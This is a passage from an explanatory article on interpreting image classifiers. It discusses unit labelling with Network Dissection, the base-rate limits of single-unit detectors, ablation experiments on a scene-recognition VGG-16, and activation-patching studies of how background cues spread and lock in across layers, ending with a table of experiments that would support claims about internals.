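That last figure is so high partly because monarchs are rare, at about one picture in 580. Even a unit that responded to every monarch and only a tenth of the other pictures would produce about 58 false alarms per monarch.

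Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. On average, pictures of buses activated these units more than other pictures did, but none of the three met the 75% criterion. They conclude that the units respond to unknown image features that are more common in one kind of object than in others.

A result from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, seems to contradict this. They labelled a unit "airplane" in a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, then tested it on ImageNet, a separate dataset. A threshold on this unit distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, giving the two groups equal weight.

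Both descriptions can be true of the same unit. Suppose a unit responds to 85.6% of airplanes and 14.4% of other pictures, and that 200 of 100,000 pictures show airplanes. It will respond to about 171 airplanes and 14,400 other pictures, so only about 1% of the pictures it responds to show airplanes. The unit provides useful evidence about airplanes, which the network can combine with evidence from other units, but it is a poor detector by itself. Under either description, the airplane test has an advantage over the one for CVCL because it used different pictures from the ones used to label the unit.

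### Switching units off

The labels and accuracy figures so far concern what activations contain. To find out what the network uses, Bau and colleagues set the output of units in the VGG-16 to zero, without retraining. They then measured how accurately the network could still tell each of 365 kinds of scene from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

For "ski resort", the four most important units in the last convolutional layer had been labelled as responding to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off these four of the layer's 512 units reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the 20 most important reduced it to 53.5%, although accuracy across all scenes hardly changed, going from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units kept and the other 492 switched off, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

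The same pattern held across all the scenes. Switching off the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while switching off the 492 least important ones lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training pictures and measured the effect on others, which avoids the selection problem described above. This is good evidence for the third level of claim, that the network depends on a different small group of units for each scene.

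If switching off a unit harms recognition of a class, that is weaker evidence that the unit's label is right. If the "snow" unit actually responds to any bright, smooth area, switching it off would still harm recognition of ski resorts. Gale and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier experiment in which researchers removed the most selective units. Recognition of the corresponding classes suffered most, but this would also happen if the units responded to an image feature only loosely associated with the class.

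Setting a unit to zero can also put the network into a state that no picture would produce, much as a white fill gives it pixels unlike any photograph. That unnatural state may cause some of the damage. One remedy is to give the unit the value it would have had for a similar picture without the snow.

### Following a background through the layers

*Inference Dynamics* takes this approach with whole regions of a picture. The experimenters start with two matched pictures, such as a duck on water and the same duck with the water replaced. They run both through the network. At a chosen layer, they take the activations at the water's position from the second run, put them into the first run, and let the network finish. Then they repeat this at every other layer. The paper calls the result withdrawability:

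withdrawability = (score with water − score after replacement) / (score with water − score without water)

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with the water and 3 without it. If replacing the activations at an early layer lowers the score to 4, the withdrawability there is (8 − 4) / (8 − 3) = 0.8, so most of the water's effect is still located where the water is. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 7, the withdrawability is 0.2, so most of the effect comes from elsewhere.

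The experimenters tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds, which has birds on land or water backgrounds, and UrbanCars, which has cars with misleading scenes and objects around them. They also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that remains at the original position.

In 80% to 89% of cases, locality fell before withdrawability did. The information spread to other positions while replacing the original ones could still undo its effect. In 86% to 93% of cases, there was a later stage, which the paper calls "lock-in", when replacing the original positions no longer did much. Lock-in typically began about 60% of the way through the network.

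The experimenters remove the network's activations at the water's position partway through its calculation, while the water stays visible in the first picture. The claim in the paper's subtitle that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed" refers to this removal. The result doesn't mean that classifiers keep using a background after an editor has deleted it from the picture, because a network processing a new picture with a white background retains no information about the water in an earlier one.

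The design of the networks may also explain some of the lock-in. Many vision transformers compute their answer from a single summary position, which the test never replaces. In the last layers of such a network, changing the values at the water's position can't affect the answer, whatever the network has learned. The timing and the similar results from the ResNet-50 are more informative. The percentages cover only pictures in which removing the background or object had already lowered the score by a set amount, so they don't show how often classifiers use backgrounds.

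To test whether the timing matters, the experimenters trained an add-on that estimates what the activations would have been without the misleading background and inserts these estimates before lock-in. Averaged over the two networks, accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Editing the background out of the picture instead gave 85.7% and 63.8%, respectively. Changing the activations changed the answers, so this is evidence about what the networks use. However, the results come from a single preprint, and the method needs a mask of the misleading region for every picture.

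If the background's influence spreads this way, an activation's position doesn't reliably show what it represents. A unit may respond at a cow's position because of the grass around the cow. The Keyhole Aperture Probe found signs of the same mixing, since activations at the object's positions changed when grey replaced the background. An experimenter therefore can't isolate the object just by ignoring the activations at background positions in a late layer.

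### Experiments that would support a claim about internals

A score on isolated objects supports none of the claims below by itself. Each needs at least one further experiment:

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The activations identify the object whatever is behind it | Train a readout on objects with some backgrounds and test it on new objects with other backgrounds. |
| This unit responds to rugs | Label it with one set of pictures and test it on another that includes rugs in rooms, floors without rugs and other flat, woven things. Report misses and false alarms, and repeat the test with random weights. |
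| The network uses this unit to recognise rugs | Replace its activation with the value from a matched picture without a rug. Count every answer that changes, and compare the effect with that of replacing other units and with the effect on other classes. |
| The network contains information about the background but doesn't use it | Show that a readout can recover the background. Then replace the activations that carry this information with those for the same object on another background, and check that the answers stay the same. |

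The second experiment would be fairly easy to run on CVCL. Researchers could label its units using half of the Massive Memory pictures, then test them on the other half and on frames from the child's home with and without the object. If the "rug" unit responded as strongly to a bare carpet as to a rug, the label would be wrong, even if the unit did well on pictures with a white background.

The last claim in the table is the hardest to support because it is a negative claim. Information about the background can be spread over many units, as in the random mixtures of AlexNet's units, and the experimenter may have replaced only some of them. The network might also use the background only when the object is small or partly hidden. An experimenter could test for this by swapping the backgrounds of such pictures, without having to find the right units. If the network's answers changed, the claim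 would be false.
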